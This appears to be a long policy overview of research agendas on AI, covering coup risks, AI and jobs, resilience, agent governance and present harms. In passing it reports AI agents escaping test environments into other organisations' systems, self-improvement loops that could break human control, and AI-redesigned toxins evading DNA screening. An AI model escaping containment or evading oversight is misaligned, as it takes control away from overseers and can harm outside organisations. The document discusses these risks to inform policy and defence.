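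The Institute's great advantage is access, since Anthropic's staff can see how a model changes their own work months before its release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported company data to examine how AI is speeding up AI development. It also said that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

The Institute's conflict of interest is equally clear. According to Anthropic, its co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which combines three of the company's research teams. Anthropic would gain if officials believed its models were extremely capable, and it could lose if they concluded that the government should be able to stop its research. Any bias could therefore run in either direction.

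OpenAI has already faced such a conflict. Tom Cunningham left its economic research team in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what it could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, he told colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The case shows why a promise to publish isn't enough, though it doesn't show that Anthropic suppresses findings. Outside researchers would need access to the underlying data, and the Institute could commit, before it knows the results, to publishing certain measurements.

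### Speculation and existing checks

Critics can reasonably object that these scenarios depend on several uncertain assumptions. An AI-enabled coup requires far more capable AI, a way to control it, and someone willing to use it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI development. IFP assessed their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up AI or what harm it would do. It called the risk of AI companies gaining too much power speculative.

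IFP still favours preparing now, provided the measures cost little or would be useful even if the danger never appears. Logging how governments use AI easily meets that test because it would also expose ordinary abuses. It is much harder to justify prioritising rules for settling other star systems, though they might eventually become important.

Another objection is that existing checks would hold. Established democracies rarely have military coups, armies test their equipment carefully, and courts can overrule leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that these checks depend on people who can refuse to take part. The checks worked in South Korea, but partly because the commanders were human. How much protection would remain therefore depends on how many such people governments replace with AI systems, and on whether those systems would also refuse.

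A determined leader could also remove the new safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but expect many potential plotters to act only if an easy opportunity appears. They also point out that a government can't change the terms of an AI company's contract on its own. But the government could buy from a company with looser terms, so contract terms would work better if all the leading developers insisted on similar ones, or if Congress wrote them into law.

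## Studying AI's effects on work and income

The main argument for putting economics first is that nearly everyone depends on wages, their own or those of someone who supports them, whereas safeguards against coups address events that may never happen. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), cites an estimate that GPT-4 could affect at least a tenth of the tasks in 80% of American jobs.

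Governments are also poorly prepared. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) points out that official statistics don't track AI use, or its effects on jobs, quickly or closely enough. The American system of unemployment support is designed for people who will soon find another job. That suits a builder who is waiting for construction to recover, but not a translator whose occupation has disappeared. Many states' systems struggled even with the temporary shock of the pandemic, taking months to introduce emergency benefit extensions.

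Economists working on this agenda try to find out what AI is doing to jobs and output now, which policies would help people who lose work, and how an economy would function if AI did most of the work. Payroll records can help answer the first question and trials can help answer the second, but economists can study the third only with models.

### Exposure and actual job loss

GovAI researchers estimate that, in the average US company, language models could directly affect 17% of the workforce's tasks. The figure rises to 47% if companies partly build the models into the software their staff use. The researchers combined existing ratings of each occupation's exposure with data on how many people each company employs in each occupation. Suppose that a company has 80 clerks, with 30% of their tasks exposed, and 20 drivers, with 5% exposed. Its overall exposure is:

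(80 × 30% + 20 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 25%

In these ratings, a task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the work. The ratings measure what the technology could do, not whether the company will use it or what will happen to the clerks if it does.

Another GovAI project, a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work, found productivity gains of 34 to 140% on most of the tasks it tested. An hour's work would then take 25 to 45 minutes. A law firm could respond by dismissing lawyers or taking on more cases, depending largely on how much more legal work clients would buy at a lower price. Radiology is an encouraging example. The economist Ilian Mihov, quoted in 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), notes that people expected AI to make radiologists useless, but hospitals now want more of them because each can read many more scans.

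The best recent review of the evidence on employment is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They completed most of their analysis in June and found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, and Carollo and colleagues expect most of the change still to come. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far.

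Harm to a small group could easily go unnoticed in the unemployment rate, which was 4.2% in June. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so if 170,000 graduates failed to find a first job, the rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers therefore need figures by age and occupation. They also need to rule out other causes of job losses. Mihov thinks some technology companies blame AI for layoffs that correct excessive hiring during and after the pandemic.

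So far AI has affected spending more clearly than jobs. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He estimated that the boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. With the rise in share prices included, the estimated effect is to raise GDP by about 0.6% and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

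These figures are much smaller than the one Furman calculated a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's finding that US growth in early 2025 would have almost vanished without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman's calculation left out only the investment itself, while the newer one estimates how the whole economy would have differed without it, including fewer imports and lower interest rates.

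Neither calculation measures how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He also stresses that his estimates come from a single model.

### Testing support for workers

Anthropic's agenda for its $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, published in July 2026, is mostly about which policies work. The company plans to make grants of $5 million to $30 million and won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At the usual grant sizes, the fund would pay for 7 to 40 projects. Anthropic's earlier programme offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and asked for findings within six months, but staff found many small grants hard to manage.

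The fund favours large randomised trials, which decide by chance who receives a programme so that researchers can attribute later differences to the programme. It will also pay for ambitious pilots and evaluations of existing programmes.

| Priority | Example of a project |
|---|---|
| How companies introduce AI | Compare AI systems designed with workers against ones that managers impose |
| Helping people change jobs | Try apprenticeships in professions where AI has taken over junior tasks |
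| Income support | Pay people enough to live on for a long period, with no conditions |
| Workers' stakes in AI growth | Give people investment accounts before any disruption arrives |
| Public investment | Guarantee public-service jobs to people who have been out of work for a long time |

One proposed experiment is a "fire drill" for mass job loss, in which a state would rapidly expand a few promising training programmes for its job seekers, as it might have to in a crisis. Some programmes designed around particular industries have substantially raised participants' incomes, but nobody knows whether they would still work if they grew quickly. Researchers could see whether teaching got worse as enrolment rose, and whether graduates found better jobs or merely competed with one another. A programme that trains 200 medical technicians might place them all, but if the state has only 2,000 openings,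 it could not do the same for 20,000, however well it taught them.

Anthropic leaves the difficult task of designing the study to applicants. If every job seeker in the state could join, researchers would have to compare them with people in other states, which is less reliable than random assignment. The state could instead expand the programmes first in randomly chosen counties, though trainees might then take jobs from people in neighbouring ones. The programmes would probably also work better in the drill than in a real crisis, when far fewer employers would be hiring.

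Evidence from one country doesn't always apply in another, let alone to a new kind of shock. One example is wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. According to Anthropic's framework, American evidence suggests that it raises employment enough to pay for itself, but Canadian and German studies are less encouraging.

The right policy also depends on how long the disruption lasts. Anthropic's plan, as summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, would begin with measures such as wage insurance while unemployment is near 5% and extend unemployment benefits if it reaches about 10%. It would add payments similar to a basic income only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. But some early measures strengthen the link between income and having a job, and that link would be part of the problem if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

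### When AI does most of the work

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, consider a much larger change. They define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and equipment can't explain. If it usually grows about 1% a year, transformative AI would raise that to at least 3 to 5%. At 3 to 5%, the same workers and equipment would produce twice as much after 14 to 23 years, instead of 70.

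The agenda sets out nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (how states use economic strength against one another), information flows, safety, human well-being, and the transition itself. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists the questions under each, which include:

- How could economists detect the early signs of explosive growth?
- Will AI displace most workers, or will demand for some kinds of labour rise?
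- Will one AI system dominate, or will many compete?
- How do the costs of making AI safe compare with the economic benefits?
- What can economics contribute to understanding meaning in a world without work?
- How could societies respond to sudden mass unemployment?

Even recognising such a change is difficult. The share of human tasks that machines can do can be a misleading measure because, as the 2024 draft points out, people have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks they did in 1800, and have moved on to new ones. The draft therefore proposes tracking many indicators together, including wages, interest rates, energy prices and the share of national income that goes to workers.

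Economic models can show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, models three scenarios for the United States. In the middle scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI, and unemployment is 4.6% instead of 3.8%. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher, but workers in cognitive occupations suffer steep job losses and falling wages.

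The model calculates how much the economy could produce, but not whether people could afford to buy it. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that people who lose their incomes spend less, which would damage the economy further. The 32% figure is the least reliable of the model's GDP estimates because it comes from the scenario in which the most people lose income.

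### Where economists disagree

One dispute is about how fast AI will change the economy. In July 2026 the researchers who wrote the transformative AI agenda helped to organise a statement warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Forbes, 2026). Furman told 冯 that he expects annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over ten years, 2.5% growth would raise output per hour by 28%, while 10% growth would raise it by 159%. Furman thinks that perhaps a tenth of companies have learned to use AI well and that most have barely begun.

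Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Furman puts the average since late 2019 at 2.1%, so Gordon will probably win only if growth falls below about 1.3% for the rest of the decade. But a win for Brynjolfsson wouldn't show that AI caused the growth. Carollo and colleagues think most of the recent improvement began before generative AI could have caused it.

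CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard companies worked their staff and equipment. A single year of such data can mislead, but these figures fit Furman's view better than the idea that an AI productivity boom has already begun.

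Economists also disagree about whether AI will mostly help workers or replace them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued both sides. He first suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people could spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. That would preserve every job only if customers bought ten times as much. A month later, in June, he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology," according to Fortune. The answer probably differs by occupation, since demand for medical scans can grow much more than demand for tax returns. It also depends on how employers introduce AI, so the fund's workplace trials could provide better evidence than further arguments about AI in general.

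If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, governments could tax it or give people a share of the ownership. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported that Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed with Senator Bernie Sanders a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines both taxation and ownership across scenarios that include a larger share of income going to capital.

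A tax can start once the gains appear, but a legislature then has to impose it on companies when they are richest and most influential. Researchers also don't know who would end up paying, because an AI company might pass a tax on computing to its customers. Shares that people already own are harder to take away, but they grow slowly. An account that starts with $5,000 and earns 7% a year holds about $9,800 after ten years, which wouldn't replace one year's wages. Anthropic proposes such accounts and accepts that they can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon. Governments could use taxes to fund the accounts.

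In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The pledge would share some of the gains, but a voluntary gift from one company does not give workers a legal claim on AI profits.

### Slow trials and company money

Trials may take too long to be useful. A trial that recruited people in 2027 and paid them a basic income for three years would finish in 2030, when AI has already transformed the economy in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Anthropic recognises this problem and wants researchers to publish what they learn at important stages instead of waiting until the end.

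Publishing early results helps some projects more than others. A fire drill could show within months that a state's offices can't process applications. But people often earn less while they are training, so early results could make a good programme look like a failure. Governments can also make some improvements without waiting for a trial. They already know that many unemployment offices use outdated computer systems, and better systems would help in almost any recession.

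The other objection is that an AI company is paying for research into the harm its products may cause. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), asks what social sciences desperate for funding will lose by taking the $200 million. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* also has ties to industry. According to disclosures published by NBER, a US economics research organisation, Agrawal owns shares in technology companies and industry provides some of the funding for Brynjolfsson's laboratory. Korinek led the work on Anthropic's scenarios.

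Anthropic can reply that outside institutions will run the studies, that it welcomes proposals beyond its five priorities, and that the agenda includes taxes on AI companies. McCrory's analysis also became public even though it contradicted Amodei's warnings, which is some evidence against censorship. However, a finding that AI has not yet eliminated many jobs also suits a company that sells AI.

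Even honest studies could leave important questions unanswered. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Promoting Competition and Supporting Workers in an Era of AI Innovation* calls for research proposals on competition between companies, electronic surveillance and job quality. All three topics matter to people who study labour rights and corporate power. None is among Anthropic's five priorities, though workplace trials could touch on surveillance and job quality. One $30 million grant from Anthropic would pay for 150 of the largest grants in Schmidt Sciences' AI at Work programme, so researchers have a strong incentive to choose the questions Anthropic prefers.

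*Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) recommends that researchers disclose industry funding more fully and do more work that doesn't depend on it. Disclosure helps readers judge a study, but governments and independent foundations would have to fund the studies that nobody has paid for.

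## Treating AI as a normal technology and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect the small effects on employment seen so far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. If they are right, researchers should study how AI fails in hospitals, banks and power grids, and governments should worry less about who may build the best models and more about how well society can withstand harm.

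### Why better models change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and diffusion, which spreads the products as people reorganise their work around them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of language models as the invention, an AI code editor as the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it as the early adopters.

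Invention can be very fast, but innovation is slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to keep each round of road tests safe. Diffusion depends on organisations, which change slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

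Organisations also have good reasons for caution. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the illness.

The share of people who use AI can make its diffusion look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures are old, but the Federal Reserve economists' findings from mid-2026 suggest the same.

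The thesis doesn't require slow progress in the models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Evidence of rapid adoption in dangerous settings would count against the thesis much more than rapid progress in models would. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that companies are adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If they are right, caution is failing to slow adoption in some of the places where Narayanan and Kapoor most expected it to.

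### Putting safety where people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against phishing belong outside the AI model, in email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because only the person asking knows how the email will be used. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers.

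They would take a similar approach to AI systems that depart from people's intentions. An organisation can give an AI agent access only to what its task requires, make the agent's actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges adopted after the flash crash of 2010.

Companies need a reason to take such precautions. When a self-driving car crashes, the cause is fairly clear, and Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo after losing its licence. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, so customers and regulators have put little pressure on the companies. An important research task is therefore to find out early which uses of AI will resemble social media in this way.

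Narayanan and Kapoor distrust nonproliferation, their term for using licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think these limits will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and will leave society unprepared if a model leaks. The limits would also make more products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

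They recommend four kinds of resilience policy instead.

| Kind of policy | Examples | Effect if AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Helpful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Hire technical experts in government; require transparency from developers | Helpful |
| Prepare for particular dangers | Set up early warnings; help defenders adopt AI; protect whistleblowers | Helpful |
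| Spread control more widely | Promote open-weight models; have several regulators instead of one | Could make AI harder to control |

The essay also proposes that policies made under uncertainty should help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. The first three kinds easily meet this standard. The fourth doesn't, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course.

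Better evidence is a goal of its own in this programme. Researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, for instance. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on such questions and require companies to report on the use and failures of their systems.

### What changed in 2026

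In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He thinks AI's dangers are not normal, because models gain abilities that even their developers don't foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling those models.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They stress that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They are also more worried about cybersecurity than in 2025, when they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. They now say AI might erode that advantage, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real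 risk, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time.

They still see resilience as the better investment. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions provide only months of delay. They also point out that automated tools have for years found far more flaws than any person could, and that defenders came to rely on them even though anyone could download them.

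The reply calls a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The government order that took Anthropic's models offline three weeks later fits all three criteria fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan had also explained that such measures are tempting because resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

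They changed their position most clearly on AI R&D automation. In 2025 they argued that the risks come mainly from the use of AI, so the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant. But Narayanan wrote in a 2026 note that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, could break human control. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. A rule against it would apply inside AI companies before they released anything, so the rule would regulate development as well as use.

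In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation whose first research direction is how to measure progress towards this kind of self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in their first tests AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They still believe that people and organisations will limit the pace of change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

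### Why people who expect fast progress agree

Many people who reject the normal technology thesis still support its policies. For example, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that because AI is so unusual, a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, allows for the possibility of superintelligence and still puts resilience at the centre of national strategy. The Singapore Consensus added a pillar on resilience this year, and Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation is also funding work on it.

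They agree largely because safeguards fail and dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers, which leaves gaps in prevention. Someone who expects rapid progress has even more reason to prepare for prevention to fail, but would choose different projects. For example, retraining a country's network engineers may be worthwhile with ten years to prepare but of little use with two.

### Software flaws and the speed of repair

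Research on adaptation takes as given what an AI system can do and how widely people can use it, and looks for ways to reduce the resulting harm. People can *avoid* a harmful use by making it less likely, *defend* against it so that an attempt does no damage, or *remedy* the damage afterwards. A society adapts by repeatedly assessing risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice.

Software flaws show how this works. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Criminals with an equally capable model could look for such flaws too. Governments and companies could respond in three ways:

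- **Avoid:** prosecute attackers, and pay people who report flaws enough that selling them to criminals is less attractive.
- **Defend:** find flaws first, repair them, and get the repairs onto users' machines quickly.
- **Remedy:** keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and practise running a hospital on paper while its computers are down.

Defenders have already tried the second of these with Mythos. *Mythos, Measured*, a report from the IT company Hexaware (Mundakkal, 2026), states that Mozilla made 271 repairs to its Firefox 150 browser after a single evaluation with the model. The figure is for repairs, not prevented attacks, and nobody knows how many of the flaws criminals would have found. Firefox is also a favourable case, because Mozilla has expert staff and most copies of the browser update automatically.

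Most organisations have fewer advantages. Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* reports critics' concern that this widens the gap between those who can find flaws and those who can fix them. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, thinks the model has helped attackers more than defenders.

A simple model shows where the delay does most damage. A published repair also tells attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital installs updates every T days, and attackers need *a* days after a repair comes out to build an attack. If repairs come out at random points in the hospital's cycle, and *a* is less than T, the average time it spends exposed to each flaw is:

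(T − a)² ÷ 2T

| Hospital installs updates | Attackers need 5 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 10.4 days exposed | 14.0 days exposed |
| Every 7 days | 0.3 days exposed | 2.6 days exposed |

If AI makes attackers five times as fast, a hospital that installs updates monthly is exposed for less than four extra days. Switching to weekly updates would remove more than 11 days of exposure. But hospitals can't install every update immediately, because they have to check that it won't disable a scanner or a drug pump. Slow organisational change delays defences as well as AI's benefits, which makes research on faster and safer updating especially valuable.

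Encryption is a more encouraging example of preparation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that three US government bodies and eight large companies have just urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Blank points out that the US standards agency had already published the first standards for it. Organisations can therefore start installing the replacement now.

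### When attack is easier than defence

Biology is the hardest case for this programme. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome. A virus also spreads by itself, so an attacker has to succeed only once.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the best time to intervene is before an attack. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, which is why they argued in their 2025 essay that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

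Screening is one of the few biological defences that researchers have tested against AI. In 2025 Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and that screening software often missed the new versions. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain harmful. The scientists ran the test on computers and did not make the proteins.

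The reply is right that the same defences work with or without AI, but AI could mean that they have to work much better. In Righetti's scenario, AI help raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic sevenfold. To bring the risk back down, new defences would have to stop six out of every seven attacks that would otherwise succeed, or about 86%. If screening stopped 97% of the attackers who ordered DNA from a participating supplier, it would reach that target only if no more than about 12% of attackers could get what they needed elsewhere:

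0.857 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.88

The 97% comes from a different kind of test, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that covering every supplier may matter as much as improving the software. It also suggests that developers' safeguards for biology are worth keeping, even if they are easy to get around, because the defences that would replace them are incomplete.

### Learning about AI agents before regulating them

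Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* applies a similar preference for evidence to AI agents. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies founded in 2016. The paper argues that nobody yet knows enough about how people will use agents, or what the effects will be, to write detailed rules. It recommends that governments start by gathering information, especially through sandboxes and testbeds, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.

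Its agenda has 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones, grouped by three things policymakers need to do: gain a basic understanding of the technology, assess its effects, and evaluate possible interventions. One sandbox could help with all three. For example, a financial regulator might let a bank give 1,000 customers an agent that pays their bills. The regulator would learn which payments people delegate and how often the agent pays the wrong person. If half the customers, chosen at random, had to confirm each payment, the regulator would also learn whether confirmation prevents mistakes.

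Such trials reveal much less about rare failures. If the agents made 20,000 payments without a serious error, statisticians could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 3 in 20,000. But if agents later made a million payments a day nationwide, that rate would still allow about 150 serious errors daily. A small trial would also miss problems that arise only when millions of agents respond to the same event at once. Regulators would need to keep monitoring after the trial and be able to suspend an agent quickly.

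Partnership on AI thought governments had time to prepare because unreliability and poor security were limiting the use of agents. That reasoning is weaker now that agents have escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Regulatory sandboxes give regulators information only about companies that choose to take part. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents would cover companies that don't take part, and would suit the agenda's emphasis on evidence.

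### Who pays for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But the cost will often fall on a school or hospital that had no say in releasing the model it now has to defend against. A company that bears none of this cost also has less reason to make its models safer. Governments could charge AI companies for some of the defences. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan already suggest taxing these companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed.

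A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the case against drastic restrictions doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality and the concentration of power become far more important than the catastrophes that most safety researchers focus on.

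## Studying present harms and the power of AI companies

Researchers who study discrimination, inequality and corporate power can start work without settling how normal a technology AI is, because it already harms people they can identify. Employers use it to screen applicants, some schools use it to recognise children's faces, and immigration officers use it to enforce the law. Software sets the pay of drivers and couriers, chatbots give dangerous advice, and data centres pollute the areas around them. These researchers begin by asking who gains from an AI system, who is harmed by it and who can refuse it.

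Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make the broadest version of this case in *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants to reduce the power of technology companies. They write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". When a landlord's software rejects a rental application, the applicant may not know that the software exists, let alone how to appeal. Brennan and her co-authors think public debate focuses too much on whether particular products are good and too little on the companies behind them. AI start-ups depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power, investment and customers, so a new competitor may do little to spread control of AI more widely.

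Even an accurate system can do harm. For example, software that perfectly predicts a shop's busy hours may leave its staff with shifts that change every week. The argument about power therefore doesn't depend on AI working badly. More capable AI would give its owners more power. Brennan and her co-authors also called the models of June 2025 shallow, but that judgement looks much weaker now that Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of software flaws.

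### Questions and methods

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. In the institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025), its director Gaia Marcus wants to know whether new systems work, whether they work in real hospitals and schools, and whether they work for everyone. The institute plans four lines of research.

| Subject | Main question | Methods |
|---|---|---|
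| The public interest | What do different communities want from AI, and where do they want none? | Public participation |
| Public services | Under what conditions does AI help patients, pupils or people who claim benefits? | Case studies; trials of ways to evaluate AI |
| Incentives | Who is best placed to manage each risk, and what would make them do it? | Studies of investors, buyers and auditors; comparisons with other risky technologies |
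| Power | Which policies would spread control over AI more widely? | Meetings with unions and consumer groups; analysis of existing proposals |

Other researchers audit systems already on sale, often without the company's help. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Competition researchers study who controls the chips, data and cloud services that AI companies need. For instance, the AI Now Institute and two partner groups publish a database of data centre developers and owners and update it every quarter.

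Public participation is difficult to organise for large numbers of people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could represent people instead. The 746 participants helped to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to represent them, and gave their views to a single AI system. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the agents as fairer than the single system.

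In a separate simulation, agents gained influence when they were instructed to write more or cooperate less, so people who were good at instructing agents could have an unfair advantage. The budget task also limited participants to moving money between four priorities. They couldn't reject the technology or change the total.

### An audit of Uber's pay algorithm

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) show what researchers can learn when workers have a legal right to their data. Uber used to base British fares on time and distance and take a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, partly from factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers could no longer see what passengers paid, and Uber forbade them to ask.

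British data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 Uber drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Drivers also helped choose what the Oxford researchers measured. Several worried about the time they spent waiting for jobs. Uber doesn't pay for this time, although British courts have ruled that it counts as work.

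The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before costs such as fuel. The last row is the first row divided by the second, which gives roughly the share of drivers' time that Uber paid for.

| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Share of time that was paid | 60% | 53% |

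Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

The audit supports Uber's claim that its average share of fares has stayed stable, with the mean still at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half the fare. It took a larger share of expensive trips and lost money on some others. Binns and colleagues also calculate that the amount Uber kept from each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38% between 2020–22 and 2023–24. They describe the pay figures as adjusted for inflation, but not this one. British retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the two periods, so the real increase may be much smaller.

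Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on 2022 trips was useless for predicting pay in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new pattern.

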